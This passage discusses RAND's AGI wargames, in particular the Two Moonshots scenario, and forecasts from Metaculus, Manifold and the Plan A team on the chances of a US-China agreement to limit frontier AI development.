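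RAND had run 52 exercises using nine scenarios by October 2025, according to Rich Girven, a member of its team. Policymakers, researchers, technologists and industry leaders spent more than 1,400 player-hours on them, or about 13 players per two-hour exercise. RAND's *"Day After" AGI Games* now puts the number of exercises in the hundreds.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) draws on six runs of Two Moonshots, the scenario closest to a bargain. Players first learn that the Chinese Communist Party has decided to spend $200 billion to build artificial general intelligence within 12 months. Then a leading American company claims to have built it already and asks for government support.

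Players who worried most about threats to humanity tended to favour an understanding with China, even if that meant giving up some of the United States' advantage. Those who worried more about falling behind wanted to speed up American development or obstruct China's. Both groups had the same intelligence reports, so their prior beliefs about the danger seem to have mattered more than anything China did in the exercise.

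They also struggled to judge whether the company's claim was true, whether the Chinese timetable was realistic, and whether the first country to succeed would keep its advantage. Those who expected the advantage to last wanted to act so fast that the government would have to bypass its usual procedures. An American government would probably have to settle these arguments internally before it could make Beijing a coherent offer. Better tests of AI systems could help, and Washington could develop them without Chinese consent.

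### What forecasters expect

Volunteers on the forecasting website Metaculus have estimated how likely a deal is. On 4 June 2026, the forecast for "US and China reach an agreement to limit frontier AI development before 2029?" was 9%, from 144 forecasters. The next day, the forecast for a stricter question, "US-China AGI-limiting treaty signed before 2030?", was 5%, from 110 forecasters.

The team behind Plan A, which has spent about a year arguing that such a deal is possible, is only a little more hopeful. Rodriguez and Cox report that the team gives Plan A or something like it a 5–20% chance, while Friedman cites individual estimates of 3–15% for Plan A. Kokotajlo puts the chance of total catastrophe at 15% even if Plan A happened.

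A slowdown could satisfy both Metaculus questions, so none of these numbers is the probability of a halt. A closer measure is *Will there be an international moratorium on frontier AGI development*, a market on the play-money site Manifold that requires serious enforcement, not just voluntary guidelines. In March 2026, it put the chance at 23% by the end of 2033, but so few people had traded on it that the figure means very little.

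All these forecasts except Plan A's were made before the incidents of July 2026, and all were made before the autumn summits. The incidents might have raised the odds of a deal, and the vague results of the summits might have lowered them again.

Older forecasts cover any treaty that controls or monitors AI development, which could include one that only requires countries to share information. In December 2024, Metaculus' *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development* gave a 35% chance that the United States and China would sign one before 2030. By August 2025, the estimate had fallen to 26%, according to Metaculus' *Forecasting AI Futures*.

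On the same page, forecasters gave only a 16% chance that both countries would be party to such a treaty by then. The gap was similar for 2035, at 40% for signing and 25% for being party. The two questions may have been answered by different people, and only 22 had answered the one about being party. But together, the figures imply that if both countries signed an AI treaty, there would be more than a one-in-three chance that at least one would not yet be party to it by the deadline, as has happened with the nuclear test ban.
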